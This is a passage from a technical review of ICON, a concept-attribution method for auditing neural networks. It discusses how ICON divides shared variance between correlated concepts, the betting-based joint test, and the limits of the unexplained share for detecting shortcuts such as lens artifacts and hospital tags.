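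*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) had already proposed a joint test of the prediction itself, which checks whether the prediction still depends on a concept once all the others are known. For example, "stick" may be related to the prediction "dog" only because dogs with sticks also have tails and paws. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the concept adds nothing. The bettor starts with 1 unit and rejects the claim on reaching 20, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. Concepts whose bets reach 20 sooner rank as more important.

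This test doesn't assume the network is linear, but it requires a way to simulate each concept's values given all the others, which is practical for about 20 concepts. It also measures concepts with CAVs or similar vectors instead of labels, so a vector that represents the wrong thing would still make the results misleading.

### Giving the overlap to the stronger concept

In network B, ICON gave the timestamp less than a fifth of the lens's importance, although the timestamp's coefficient was two thirds as large. The gap widens as the correlation between them rises. At a correlation of 0.9, the lens would get an importance of 0.92 and the timestamp 0.03. An auditor would probably dismiss the timestamp, even though the network uses it.

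The rule can also give a high score to a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose that an activation depends equally on two independent concepts, with coefficients of 0.6, and that the list also includes an index built from both, which has a correlation of 0.7 with each. The index correlates more strongly with the activation (0.84) than either concept does, so it goes first and gets 0.71. The two concepts that the network uses share about 0.01.

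Statisticians have long objected to rules of this kind. Grömping warned that letting the data choose a single order "can deliver quite arbitrary allocations". Grömping's 2015 review, *Variable importance in regression models*, calls sequential shares unacceptable for correlated variables unless the variables have a natural order. The ICON researchers cite this review when they introduce their rule.

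The ICON researchers reply that no analysis of the data can determine which concept the overlap belongs to, so any rule is a convention. They chose one that produces few false alarms, which suits a first screening. They also point out that an analyst can see from the weights in v which concepts share variance. Both points are fair, but in a safety audit, missing a shortcut may be worse than investigating a false alarm. An auditor could report a range for each concept, from its share when added last to its share alone. For the timestamp in network B, that range would be 0.12 to 0.49, which is a good reason to look further.

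### What the unexplained share can reveal

The most useful thing ICON adds is the unexplained share, which can show that the concept list is incomplete, unlike a TCAV score or a probe's accuracy. In the skin networks, this share was about 80 percent or more in every inner layer. At the logits, it was about 55 percent for the network trained without lenses and 42 percent for the one trained with lenses in 40 percent of melanomas. A large unexplained share is to be expected here because the list contained diagnoses and artifacts but not the colour or shape of the lesion.

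The researchers acknowledge that the remainder mixes concepts missing from the list with concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly. An example of the second kind is the hard feature in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, which is whether the sum of four entries is odd. This feature has no correlation with any single entry, so an analyst who listed the four entries as concepts would find no trace of it. The researchers suggest nonlinear versions of partial least squares as future work. They also concede that the remainder shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

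If a shortcut is missing from the list, however, part of its effect can be attributed to a correlated concept that the network doesn't use. Without "lens" on the list for network A, the unexplained share would rise from 0.36 to 0.84, and the unused timestamp would get the other 0.16. Joint testing corrects only for the concepts on the list. When a vector for "building" responds to sky, as in *Probing the Probes*, joint testing helps only if "sky" is on the list.

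The outcome can hide a missing shortcut even better. Suppose a network recognises a disease mainly by a hospital's tag. Its logit is 0.9 × tag plus noise, and the tag has a correlation of 0.8 with the disease. If the tag isn't on the list, the disease accounts for 52 percent of the variance and 48 percent remains unexplained. A sound network whose logit had the same correlation with the disease would give identical figures. None of the paper's experiments removes a known shortcut from the list to see whether the unexplained share would reveal the omission.

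The researchers recommend supplying every labelled concept available, since longer lists did not make ICON less accurate in their simulation. They also recommend following up its results with targeted tests. An analyst who suspects the tag can label a few hundred pictures for it and repeat the analysis. In this example, the tag's share would then be 81 percent, the disease's share would fall from 52 percent to zero, and the unexplained share would fall to 19 percent.
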